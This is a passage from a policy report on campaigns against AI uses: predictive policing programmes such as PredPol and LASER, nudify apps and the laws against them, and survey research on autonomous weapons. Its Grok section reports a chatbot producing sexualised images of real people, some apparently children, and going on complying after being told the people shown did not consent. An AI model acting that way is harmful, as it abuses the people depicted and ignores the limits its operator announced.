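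The Oakland data came from a 2016 simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, which became a standard citation against PredPol. They fed the city's drug records into the company's published algorithm, which kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods. PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, replied that this was why the company had never used data on drug crimes or arrests, according to *Was It Racist?*, an article in the Santa Cruz weekly *Good Times*.

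His reply is sound but incomplete. Los Angeles police used PredPol only for car theft and theft from cars, which they mostly learn about from the owners. The simulation showed what the algorithm would do with data that PredPol said it did not use. But victims' reports aren't neutral either, since Americans reported fewer than half of violent and property crimes to the police in 2022, and reporting rates differ between groups. The feedback argument is more persuasive against person-based systems that count a person's encounters with police, as one in Los Angeles did.

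### What the field trials found

PredPol's developers ran the most favourable tests themselves. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) compared the algorithm with police crime analysts in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. The algorithm and the analysts each placed 20 prediction boxes per shift. In Maidstone, Kent, where officers did not receive the predictions, 9.8% of crimes fell inside the algorithm's boxes and 6.8% inside the analyst's. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, the figures on days without patrols to the boxes were 4.7% and 2.1%. The algorithm was clearly better at forecasting than the analysts, but it missed more than 90% of crimes.

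In three Los Angeles divisions, officers patrolled boxes chosen by an algorithm on some days and by an analyst on others. The researchers assigned the days at random, and the officers did not know which boxes were the algorithm's. Patrols of the algorithm's boxes reduced crime by an average of 7.4%. With the analysts' boxes, the fall was 3.5%, too small to distinguish from chance. The margins of error overlap so much that the trial cannot show that the algorithm did better than the analysts, as Brantingham and Mohler acknowledged in a later paper. Software that only matched an analyst could still save one and a half to two hours of the analyst's day.

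The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, notes in its review of the evidence that several of the researchers had a financial stake in PredPol. It also reports that crime fell by 8% and 9% in two Atlanta zones that tried the software in 2013 but rose in zones without it. But RAND, a research organisation, ran a randomised trial of a different forecasting model in Shreveport, Louisiana, and found no meaningful fall in property crime. In a Philadelphia experiment, sending marked cars to predicted areas reduced property crime, while the other tactics tested made no meaningful difference. The effect was hard to measure precisely because the areas were so small and had so little crime.

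The Los Angeles trial also provided a rare field test for racial bias. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, found no significant difference between algorithm days and analyst days in the proportions of arrested people who were Black, Latino or white. Police made about twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's boxes as inside the analysts', but more crime happened there too, and arrests per crime were no higher.

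This is evidence against the claim that PredPol made arrests more biased than they already were, but it doesn't show that the arrests were fair. If the analysts' maps reflected biased policing, the study would not detect the same bias in the algorithm. The study also counted only arrests, leaving out the many people officers stop and question but do not arrest. The paper warned that the result might not hold for software that used arrest data or personal information.

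The best argument for place-based forecasting comes from older research on concentrated patrols. Mohler and colleagues describe another Philadelphia experiment, in which officers patrolled high-crime areas on foot for 16 hours a day, five days a week. Those areas had 23% fewer crimes than comparable ones. Crime clusters, and police who spend time in the right places can prevent some of it. A department with few officers has good reason to want better forecasts, but it also has to send officers to the places the forecasts identify.

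### Los Angeles

In 2011 the Los Angeles Police Department began using PredPol in its Foothill area and started Operation LASER, which combined both forms of predictive policing. LASER's designers compared it to laser surgery, with violent offenders as the tumours. By 2018 the programme had spread to 16 of the city's 21 police areas.

LASER's place-based half directed officers to zones with many gun crimes. Under the other half, the Chronic Offender Program, each area had to list at least 12 people. The original rules gave a person five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, a previous arrest with a handgun and a violent crime on his record. Each "quality police contact" in the past two years added a point. Staff said this meant an encounter connected with a gun, but the programme's documents did not define it. A high score encouraged officers to seek a person out,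 and the resulting contact could raise the score further.

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group, led the opposition. Its May 2018 report, *Before the Bullet Hits the Body*, argued that the programmes relied on data from racial profiling and made poor neighbourhoods less safe, according to Courthouse News. The coalition's Hamid Khan told the city's police commission that under data-driven policing "people are numbers, people are statistics", MyNewsLA reported. He objected to the method itself, as campaigners against autonomous weapons do when they complain of digital dehumanisation.

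The coalition also asked the inspector general, who investigates the police for the civilian commission, to review the programmes, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime*. The commission held a special meeting in July 2018 and ordered a review in August. That month the department suspended the list of chronic offenders, but the public did not find out until March 2019.

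The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) found that police areas chose their chronic offenders very differently, and that two had ignored the point scores. Of the 637 people in the database, 112 had a score of zero. Among those with a detailed score, 44% had no more than one arrest for a violent crime, and about half had no gun arrest. The racial makeup of the active list roughly matched that of people arrested for violent crimes, but this is evidence against racial bias in the list only if those arrests were unbiased.

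Both programmes also intruded on people less than their critics feared. Officers who went looking for a listed person usually failed to find him. About half of the police time recorded in LASER zones came from out-of-service vehicles, many of them parked at police stations inside the zones. In January 2019 police cars made 24,247 visits to PredPol boxes, and 74% lasted less than a minute. Most of those officers were probably just driving through. Such brief visits were unlikely to harm residents much or prevent much crime.

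The inspector general could not establish that either programme worked. Between 2017 and 2018, violent crime fell by 5% inside LASER zones and 4% outside them. The department's research partner had credited LASER with cutting homicides in one area from 36 to 16 in a year, but a single area's yearly count can change that much for many reasons.

In April 2019, a day after commissioners questioned the programmes at a public meeting, the police chief, Michel Moore, and other leaders ended LASER. The department's spokesman said of the data, "It was inconsistent. We're pulling back" (Los Angeles Times, *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders*, 2019). The coalition deserves much of the credit, because it had asked for the review that exposed the inconsistencies, which the department gave as its reason for ending the programme. Moore had defended the programmes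 at the meeting, so he apparently hadn't already been planning to end them.

The coalition's role in ending PredPol is less clear. In October 2019 it organised a letter from 450 academics against the software. On 15 April 2020 Moore announced that the department would immediately stop using it because of the pandemic's effect on the city's finances. He spoke of projected costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020). Khan rejected this explanation and told BuzzFeed News, "This was clearly the community rising up."

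Moore's explanation is a little odd, because the inspector general had recorded a year earlier that the department was getting PredPol free. Perhaps the company had decided to start charging. If so, a real budget crisis would have forced the department to decide whether to keep PredPol, when it had no proof that the program worked and knew that keeping it would mean more protests. The campaign probably made the decision easier, but a chief short of money might have dropped PredPol without it.

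The department did not give up on place-based policing. When it ended LASER, Moore's memo proposed smaller "micro" hot spots of about 500 by 500 feet, the size of a PredPol box.

### Santa Cruz, Oakland and New Orleans

Santa Cruz, where PredPol had its headquarters, began a trial of the software in 2011. Burglaries over six months were 11% lower than in the previous six months, but only 4% lower than in the same period a year earlier. The second comparison is better because it allows for the seasons, though neither can separate the software's effect from ordinary variation. Andy Mills imposed a moratorium when he became police chief in 2017. A sergeant later told him that many officers had already stopped using PredPol because they didn't think it worked.

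Justin Cummings, Santa Cruz's first Black male mayor, proposed a ban on predictive policing with two colleagues in January 2020. The ACLU of Northern California expected a council vote in April and listed supporters including the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, and Color of Change, a racial justice group. On 23 June, a month after George Floyd's murder, the council voted unanimously for the ban, which also covered facial recognition. A final vote was due on 11 August, according to Route Fifty's *Santa Cruz bans predictive policing* (2020).

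The *Surveillance technology ordinance* (2020) forbids city departments to obtain or use predictive policing software unless the council first approves it by resolution. Before approving it, the council must find that the technology "meets scientifically validated and peer reviewed research", protects civil rights and "will not perpetuate bias". The rule is therefore a moratorium with demanding conditions rather than a ban. The ACLU's Matt Cagle called it "ironclad". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Santa Cruz becomes the first U.S. city to ban predictive policing*, PredPol supported the ordinance, and MacDonald said that his software already met the conditions.

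Both were partly right. It is very hard to prove that a police tool will never perpetuate bias, so a council that wants to keep the software out can always say that the proof is missing. But the ordinance names no independent body to judge the evidence, so the final safeguard is a majority vote, as it is for any city ordinance. A later council that wanted the software could cite the Los Angeles trial, which was peer reviewed and found no added bias in arrests.

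Brian Hofer of Oakland's privacy commission pointed to the lack of results. "You guys told us this was going to save lives. Where's the data?" he asked, according to KQED. The Oakland City Council then prohibited both predictive policing and biometric surveillance in its *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021).

New Orleans, too, banned predictive policing after its police had given it up. The ban was part of the December 2020 ordinance that also prohibited facial recognition. Police had used Palantir software since 2012 to look for likely offenders and victims of gun violence, without the knowledge of several council members. The Verge, a technology news site, revealed the arrangement in February 2018, and the city let it lapse within weeks.

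### PredPol's decline

PredPol had about 50 client agencies in 2020. It changed its name to Geolitica in 2021 and increasingly sold tools for managing patrols. The police department in San Ramon, California, bought the cheapest package, which included no automated predictions. In September 2023, Wired reported that the company would close at the end of the year.

The most damaging test of its software came a few days later, in The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023). Reporters compared 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, from February to December 2018 with crimes reported to the police. They counted a prediction as correct if the predicted type of crime occurred in the predicted box during a shift of more than eleven hours. Fewer than 100 predictions, or less than half a per cent, were correct. The reporters excluded boxes that officers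 visited, because a patrol might have prevented the crime.

The Plainfield figure makes the software look worse than it was. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, the algorithm placed roughly 4,700 boxes on days when officers did not have its predictions, and 46 crimes fell inside them. By The Markup's measure, the algorithm was right about 1% of the time and the human analyst about 0.4%, in a trial that the software's developers considered a success. A burglary is unlikely on a given block on a given day, so most boxes will be empty however good the forecast is. The Plainfield figure alone cannot show that an analyst would have done better.

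PredPol's output in Plainfield shows why officers lost interest. The software made about 80 predictions a day, but the city's worst day in that period had 22 reported crimes of all types. The police said they never used the predictions to direct patrols. The contract listed $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for a second, and Captain David Guarino said the money might have been better spent on a summer mentoring programme. Police in Palo Alto and Mountain View, California, also dropped PredPol because they saw no results.

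These cancellations suggest that PredPol would have lost many customers even if nobody had protested. Its price was low, but a department that never acts on a forecast gains nothing from it. The campaigns may still have kept other cities from buying it, though decisions not to buy leave little evidence. Their influence is clearer in the end of LASER and in the ordinances, which the software's poor performance alone would not have produced.

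SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers, acquired some of its technology and moved its customers to its own patrol software, ResourceRouter. SoundThinking said it had not bought any of Geolitica's code for predicting crime. But it had bought HunchLab, another predictive policing product, in 2018. EFF warned that when companies bundle such products, a city that buys one tool can end up with several that its elected officials never examined.

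### The European and British rules

In the European Union, campaigners sought to ban both forms of predictive policing. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to prohibit systems based on profiling, location or past criminal behaviour. The ban in the final AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, is much narrower. It prohibits AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime "based solely on the profiling" of that person or on their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their behaviour.

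The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. A system that uses only a man's age, address and debts to predict that he will steal is illegal. If it also uses objective, verifiable facts about his involvement in crime, police can argue that it no longer relies solely on profiling. The Act also expressly permits AI that supports a human assessment of whether someone took part in a crime, if that assessment already rests on such facts. Forecasts about places generally fall outside the ban because they do not assess a person.

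Neither Los Angeles programme would clearly have broken this rule. PredPol's forecasts were about boxes on a map rather than people. LASER did list people, but partly on the basis of their arrests, and analysts added up the points using a fixed formula, which may not count as AI. The Act treats some other systems for assessing a person's risk of offending as high-risk, so police can use them if they meet its requirements on testing and oversight.

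Britain has no equivalent of the Act. *Automated Racism*, a February 2025 report by Amnesty International UK, found that at least 33 police forces, almost three-quarters of the total, had used predictive systems. Thirty-two had used place-based systems and 11 person-based ones. Amnesty called for a ban on both. The totals include very different tools, some no longer in use, so they don't measure how much prediction influenced police work.

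Siân Berry, a Green member of Parliament, then proposed an amendment to the government's Crime and Policing Bill that would have banned police from using AI, automated decisions or profiling to assess how likely people or groups were to commit crimes. A few other members supported it, but the House of Commons passed the bill without it in June 2025. In 2019, when Liberty asked police forces to end predictive policing, it could identify only 14 that had used such programs or planned to.

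The British government was moving in the opposite direction. In April 2025 the civil liberties group Statewatch revealed that the Ministry of Justice was studying whether data on offenders could help predict who would commit murder. The ministry first called this the "homicide prediction project" and later renamed it "sharing data to improve risk assessment". Officials said it was only research. In August the government announced £4 million for a crime map of England and Wales, due by 2030, that would use AI to forecast where knife crime and other offences were likely to happen.

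### Border Patrol's traffic stops

The US Border Patrol now runs the largest known American programme of this kind. It monitors millions of drivers across the country for suspicious journeys, as Byron Tau and Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported in November 2025. Cameras record number plates, and an algorithm flags cars based on where they came from, where they are going and which route they took. Agents may then ask local police to stop the driver. The officer gives an ordinary reason for the stop, such as speeding or an air freshener hanging from the mirror, and may then question the driver and search the car.

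US Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, said that it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, under strict rules. Smugglers have to use roads, and an unusual route can be a real clue, but many innocent people also make odd journeys. A driver who thinks an air freshener caused the stop has no reason to challenge the algorithm that flagged them. To judge whether the programme works, outsiders would need to know how many flagged drivers were carrying nothing illegal.

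This resembles person-based predictive policing, since it singles out drivers before anyone has reported a crime. The Santa Cruz ordinance defines the technology broadly enough to cover software that profiles likely offenders this way, but it binds only city departments. It also excuses staff who inadvertently receive a prediction they did not request, provided the city publishes a record of it. A Santa Cruz officer who stopped a car on an unsolicited tip from a federal agent might therefore comply with the ordinance, particularly if the agent had not mentioned that an algorithm chose the car.

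## Apps that make fake nude images

The campaign against nudify apps is the best test of whether opponents of a single AI application can win quickly, because almost nobody defends the apps in public and no government agency needs them. By contrast, armies want autonomous weapons and police forces want facial recognition. In October 2023, students in New Jersey and Texas made fake nudes of classmates. Nineteen months later the United States had a federal law against publishing such images, and by December 2026 the European Union had banned the apps themselves.

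Nudify apps produce pictures with a real person's face and an invented body. Many older laws against "revenge porn" covered only genuine images, so they often did not apply. Lawmakers can ban sharing such pictures, making them, or supplying the tool. In Minnesota, a man used a commercial website to make sexual images of more than 80 women he knew. The women found no law he had clearly broken, because nobody could show that he had shared the images.

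### How many people the apps affect

Thorn, an American child-protection group, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for a 2025 report. About 6% said that someone had made a fake nude of them, and 13% knew someone who had been a victim as a minor. In February 2026 UNICEF, the UN children's agency, estimated from surveys in 11 countries that at least 1.2 million children had been victims in the past year. These surveys miss anyone who never learned that an image existed.

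Counts of public figures avoid that problem but have others. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They report that one in six of the women is depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Only eight of the 46 women they counted, or about one in 35 of all women members, had a manipulated image online at the time. Many of the others were counted because their portrait appeared next to a link to a nudify app, or because they came up in search results for images that may never have existed.

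The victims are mostly women. The same search found only four men. Greens/EFA's *Protect women from AI nudifier apps*, a campaign page by the Green group in the European Parliament, cites sexualised deepfakes of 147 European politicians, 138 of them women.

### Parents, prosecutors and a lack of opponents

The most effective American campaigners were two 14-year-olds and their mothers. Francesca Mani's school in Westfield, New Jersey, told her she was among the girls in the fake pictures, and she and her mother, Dorota, began lobbying legislators within weeks. Elliston Berry, from Aledo, Texas, tried for about nine months to get Snapchat to remove the images of her, and the company did so only after Senator Ted Cruz's office contacted it. Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, then wrote a federal bill that set a deadline for removing such images. Groups that work with victims of sexual violence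 supported it, as did the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which had also signed the open letter against sex robots.

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudify sites under existing rules on unfair business practices. The sites had drawn more than 200 million visits in six months. In Britain, Charlotte Owen, a member of the House of Lords, took up survivors' demand that making a fake nude image should be a crime even if nobody shares it. In April 2025 the Children's Commissioner for England, Rachel de Souza, called for a ban on the apps.

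These campaigners had an advantage over people who fight facial recognition or military AI because they could name the victim, show the harm and point to a product with no other purpose. Their opponents also had little money at stake. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, estimated in 2025 that 85 nudify sites together made up to $36 million a year, about a seventh of what Google executives had once expected to earn annually from Project Maven. Large technology companies made a little money from the sites' advertising, hosting and app-store fees, but could easily give up that income. Meta, Google, TikTok and X all endorsed Cruz's bill.

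### The Take It Down Act

The Senate passed the Take It Down Act unanimously, and the House of Representatives passed it by 409 votes to 2. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, after his wife, Melania, campaigned for it. The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is genuine or a "digital forgery". The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime.

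Since 19 May 2026, websites and apps that host users' content have also had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, enforces this rule. The Act does not ban making and keeping a fake nude of an adult, and it does not mention the apps that generate such images.

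Most of the criticism concerned the 48-hour rule. The Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that people would use it to remove lawful material, such as news photographs or consensual pornography, because a platform that must decide within two days will usually delete before checking. American copyright law, which has a similar procedure, lets the person who posted the material object and penalises those who knowingly make false claims. The Take It Down Act contains neither protection. But it shields platforms from liability for removing lawful images in good faith, so deletion is the safe choice. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a survivors' organisation that had sought a federal criminal law for years, supported the criminal part of the Act but opposed the removal duty for similar reasons.

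Trump gave critics more grounds for concern when he told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online. That same month he dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission. Thomas Massie, one of the two Republicans who voted against the bill, called it "ripe for abuse".

Supporters replied that a request must be signed, identify the image, and include a good-faith statement that the person shown did not consent. The definition does not cover political criticism without nudity. They also argued that a longer deadline would defeat the purpose because strangers can copy a picture thousands of times in a week, as Berry's experience with Snapchat suggested.

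The missing protections would not have delayed the removal of images, though supporters are right that speed matters. A platform could remove an image within 48 hours and restore it later if the person who posted it showed that the request was false. Congress could have included such a procedure without weakening the Act for victims. How often people misuse the rule is still unknown, because the Act does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or refuse.

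The crime itself raises a separate constitutional question. The highest courts of several states, including Illinois, Vermont and Minnesota, have upheld laws against sharing genuine intimate images, mainly because they expose something private. A fake nude exposes nothing private because the body is invented, and if it is labeled as fake, it may not deceive anyone either. The remaining justification is the humiliation of being made into a sexual object in front of others. Most judges will probably accept this for a realistic image of a private person, but satire about politicians is a harder case.

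### Grok in January 2026

X, Elon Musk's social network, has a built-in chatbot called Grok, made by his company xAI. At the end of December 2025, users discovered that they could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to show her in a bikini or transparent clothing. Grok posted the result publicly, where the woman and her followers could see it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, examined a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group counted swimwear as sexualised and did not check whether the people shown had consented, so the number of victims is uncertain.

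On 9 January, X limited the image tool in public replies to paying subscribers. British officials objected that this turned the abuse into a premium service. On 14 January, the company announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. In the following days, Reuters journalists tested Grok with photographs of themselves and colleagues, and told it that the people shown did not consent. It still produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts.

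Governments acted much faster than they usually do against a technology company. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop on the 16th, and the European Commission opened formal proceedings against X on the 26th. The US Senate unanimously passed a bill to let victims sue the people who make fake nude images of them, and sent it to the House.

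Before the Grok case, campaigners had been fighting small, often anonymous websites. Grok had millions of users and belonged to the world's richest man, so politicians had a famous opponent and could no longer treat the problem as limited to a few disreputable apps. The case also showed that a rule covering only products sold as nudify apps would miss a general chatbot that makes the same kind of images on request.

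### British law reaches the tools

Sharing a fake intimate image has been a crime in England and Wales since January 2024. In 2025 Parliament made it an offence to create one or ask someone else to create one, but ministers did not immediately bring the new offences into force. The Grok controversy prompted them to do so in February 2026, according to *Non-consensual Intimate Images*, a note by the law firm Wiggin. Owen and the survivors had already won the change in the law before the controversy, which made it take effect sooner.

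The government had also promised to ban the tools in December 2025, before most people had heard of the problem with Grok. In February, the ministers responsible presented the new clause as fulfilling that promise and answering an amendment from Gabby Bertin, a Conservative peer (Hanson and Levitt, 2026, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*). The resulting Crime and Policing Act became law at the end of April. It criminalises making, adapting, supplying or offering a tool that generates fake intimate images, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*.

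The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) goes further for tools that generate sexual images of children, making it an offence merely to possess one, with a maximum sentence of five years. Internet providers have a defence if they stored the tool without knowing what it was and removed it promptly once they knew. These provisions had not come into force by August. In October the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on the offences covering tools that make images of adults.

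The Act also sets the same deadline as the American law. Platforms must remove an intimate image and any copies within 48 hours of a valid report, and chatbots such as Grok must protect users from illegal content, according to UK Tech News' *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026). In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of such images.

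### The European ban

The scandal probably made the most difference in the EU. The changes to the AI Act that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 did not mention nudify apps. National governments added a ban to their negotiating position in March 2026, and the European Parliament added its own at about the same time, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by another law firm, Cuatrecasas. Members of Parliament had started the effort, but Köver (2026) observes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that Grok drew more public attention than any of the small providers had.

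Parliament approved the package in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The same vote postponed other parts of the Act, so the figures do not measure support for the ban. Supporters of the ban were lucky that it was part of this package. A separate bill would have needed a new proposal from the Commission and probably years of negotiation, whereas the package had to pass quickly, before the rules it postponed took effect.

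The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) forbids AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexual activity, without explicit consent. A company breaks the rule by supplying a system in either of two situations:

- It intends the system to produce such material.
- The system foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material without significant technical modification, and the company has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this.

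The second situation covers general chatbots. Safeguards include refusing certain requests, filtering the output and acting on reports of misuse. The regulation's standard for them is the best current practice, and they do not have to be perfect. That is sensible, because researchers have found ways around the protections of OpenAI's and Google's models too.

AlgorithmWatch, a German group that usually argues for stricter rules on AI, warned against making developers of open-source models liable for everything others do with their models. It feared that such liability would stifle independent research and leave the market to a few large companies. The final rules largely address this concern. Köver explains that someone who strips the safeguards from an open model becomes responsible for the altered version. This is fair to the original developer, but it leaves regulators to pursue a person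 who may be anonymous.

Lawmakers also tried to head off free-speech objections by excluding cartoons, artistic nudes that aren't realistic, and partly nude pictures in which intimate parts stay covered. Because of the last exclusion, the ban doesn't cover many of the pictures that led to it, since a woman whom Grok put in a bikini isn't showing intimate parts as the regulation defines them. The American offence has the same gap. The English offences also cover pictures of people in underwear, so they probably apply to more of the Grok images.

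A less obvious gap is that the AI Act does not apply to individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes. A man who makes a fake nude of a colleague at home and keeps it therefore appears to be outside the ban, although the ban does cover the company that sold him the service. A separate EU directive requires member states to punish people who make such images of adults and then publish them, but governments have until June 2027 to comply, and the directive does not cover images that stay private. Some countries' own criminal laws are stricter.

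| Place | Sharing an image of an adult | Making one | Supplying the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal crime since May 2025 | Not a federal crime in itself | Banned in Minnesota |
| England and Wales | Crime since January 2024 | Crime since February 2026 | Crime under the Act of April 2026 |
| European Union | Member states must make publication a crime by June 2027 | AI Act bans it, except for purely personal use | Banned since 2 December 2026 |

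Minnesota's ban was the first in the country, and by June legislators in Pennsylvania were working on a similar bill, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *‘Nudification’ apps have states ‘scrambling’ to hold big tech accountable* (2026). The women whose acquaintance had gone unpunished were among those who campaigned for Minnesota's ban, which lets victims sue the provider. xAI asked a court to block the law and lost, according to Sunil's *New Minnesota law bans AI ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). X had endorsed the federal Act the year before, but the duties proposed then fell on people who publish images and sites that host them, while Minnesota's law could make xAI liable for what its own model produced.

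### What is still online

The campaign has had some effect on the market without needing a ban on the apps. By mid-2025, 10 of the 16 sites that Chiu had sued were offline or closed to Californians, and one operator had agreed to pay $100,000. A British company withdrew its nudify services from Australia after the regulator there warned it. Mr. Deepfakes, then the largest site for sharing sexual deepfakes, closed in May 2025 when a company it relied on stopped serving it.

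App stores have been slower to act. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, found 102 apps in Apple's and Google's stores that could digitally undress people. The apps had 705 million downloads in total, but many were general image editors, so most downloads probably had nothing to do with nudity. Apple and Google removed dozens after the group and reporters asked about them. Apple has since banned apps that generate intimate images without consent and added a rule against hiding harmful features from its reviewers, according to CaraComp's *Deepfake Protection* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face-comparison software. Grok was still in Apple's store after these changes.

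Prosecutions have begun, but they are few compared with the number of images. In Spain, a youth court used existing laws to put 15 boys on probation in 2024 for fake nudes of girls in Almendralejo. The first conviction under the Take It Down Act came in April 2026, when an Ohio man who had also stalked his victims pleaded guilty. According to IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026), British police have struggled with cases involving Grok because suspects are anonymous, platforms hold the evidence and the companies are abroad. In 2025 Ofcom fined the operator of one nudify site £50,000 for failing to check visitors' ages rather than for the service it sold.

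The EU's ban took effect on 2 December 2026. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudify sites still opened in Germany and Italy that morning. The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, 6.3 million of them from the EU. These visits came before the ban, so they cannot show whether it works, but they suggest that demand remained strong after three years of scandals, lawsuits and new criminal offences.

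The same investigation tested ten sites with a realistic picture of a woman who does not exist. None refused it because of its content, and six returned a nude for free. This does not prove that the sites broke the ban, which protects only identifiable people. But most of them seemed to rely on users ticking a box to confirm that they had consent, which does not establish that the person pictured agreed. At least two of the sites apparently sent the pictures to Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and several depended on Cloudflare and Google to operate.

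That dependence may be the most practical target. A site's owner can hide behind a shell company, but the site also needs hosting, a way to take payments and a place in search results, and the firms that provide these are easier to find and hold responsible. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to impose duties on them. The European Commission took a step toward this on the first day of the ban, when it asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep nudify apps off their services, according to its *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. The ban carries the same maximum fines as the AI Act's other prohibitions.

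Not every country was ready to enforce the ban. Germany's regulator had received more than 40 new posts for its duties under the AI Act, but the Austrian Green party complained that Austria had still not named a responsible authority (Grüne, 2026). Regulators also need a lawful way to check whether a site will make fake nude images of real people without their consent. Mantzarlis suggests letting them test sites with photographs donated by volunteers.

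## What the cases have in common and where they differ

All seven campaigns attracted public attention, but far fewer changed how people used the technology. The table lists short answers to the six questions for each campaign.

| Campaign against | Public issue? | Promises? | Binding rule? | How much of the demand? | Did practice change? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex robots | Yes | None of note | Houston's ban on use at business premises | Very little | Not because of the campaign | Too little to judge |
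| Autonomous weapons | Yes | Some governments and companies | None | None in law | Armies moved towards the weapons | Google withdrew its promise |
| Military contracts | Yes | Google's AI Principles | None | Part: Google let one contract lapse | Suppliers changed, the work went on | Google's promise lasted under seven years |
| US police facial recognition | Yes | Three large companies ended or paused sales | Bans in about 20 cities | Most of it, for about 2% of Americans | Probably fewer searches | Mostly, with reversals in Virginia and New Orleans |
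| Biometric surveillance in Europe | Yes | Leading members of the European Parliament | EU ban on live police use | Part, with three exceptions | Little in the EU; use grew in Britain | Too early to judge |
| Predictive policing | Yes, locally | Few | Ordinances in three cities, narrow EU ban | Most of it, in those cities | Use fell, largely because results were poor | PredPol closed, similar tools remain |
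| Nudify apps | Yes | New app-store rules | US crime of publishing; supply bans in the EU, England and Wales, and Minnesota | Most of it | Some sites closed, popular ones stayed open | Too early to judge |

All of the campaigns got publicity, so publicity cannot explain why some achieved more than others. Four obtained binding rules that applied beyond a single kind of business, but in each case practice changed less than the wording of the rule would suggest.

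### Four ways to describe the harm

Campaigners who could name a victim got laws fastest, but legislators and courts tend to limit the remedy to the kind of harm that victim suffered. Robert Williams's false arrest led to a rule about photo lineups, and Sewell Setzer's death helped bring about safeguards for minors who use companion chatbots. Even with nudify apps, Congress first penalized publishing the images, and bans on supplying the apps came later.

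Complaints about bias brought allies together in American cities but lost force as the software improved. An objection based on dignity does not weaken as the technology improves, because even a weapon that never makes a mistake treats its target as a pattern of data. Rosert and Sauer's *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* advises campaigners to put dignity first for this reason, since the argument that the weapons are unlawful because they cannot tell civilians from fighters would no longer apply once they could.

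A campaign that starts before a product is in use often has only warnings about future harm, which are the easiest arguments for officials to put off. Opponents of sex robots never overcame this problem, and defenders of the American facial recognition bans faced it again when residents' attention turned to crime.

Some opposition does not depend on predicted harm. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that most opponents of AI companionship, AI-generated art and AI in legal work disregarded the possible risks and benefits. These opponents are unlikely to change their minds when the product improves, but the sex robot campaign shows that such opposition does not lead to laws by itself.

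### Survey experiments on autonomous weapons

Researchers have tested several of these arguments on the public in surveys about autonomous weapons. In 2013 Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, found that about 55% of Americans opposed the weapons when the question gave no context. Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania then tested how firm that opposition was. *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Horowitz 2016) reports that support rose among people in his American convenience sample who read that the weapons would protect US troops or work better than the alternatives. He concluded that it was too early to say the weapons violate the "public conscience", a standard in the law of war that campaigners cite.

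In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter objected that Horowitz had tested only arguments in favour of the weapons and had asked people what was useful rather than what was right. By Carpenter's account, 48% of Horowitz's respondents opposed the weapons before any prompting, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure, while 50% were opposed even after favourable prompts. If those figures are comparable, the new supporters had previously been unsure, not opposed. But Carpenter does not say which prompt the 50% had read.

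Horowitz replied that he had never claimed to measure conscience, and that he left out unfavourable prompts because Carpenter had already shown that most people start out opposed. His design cannot show what people would think after hearing both sides, but his findings are still useful to campaigners because governments that want the weapons will make the arguments he tested. According to *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a lecture report in the student newspaper The Colgate Maroon-News, Horowitz also found that moral qualms faded when people learned that America's adversaries were already deploying the weapons.

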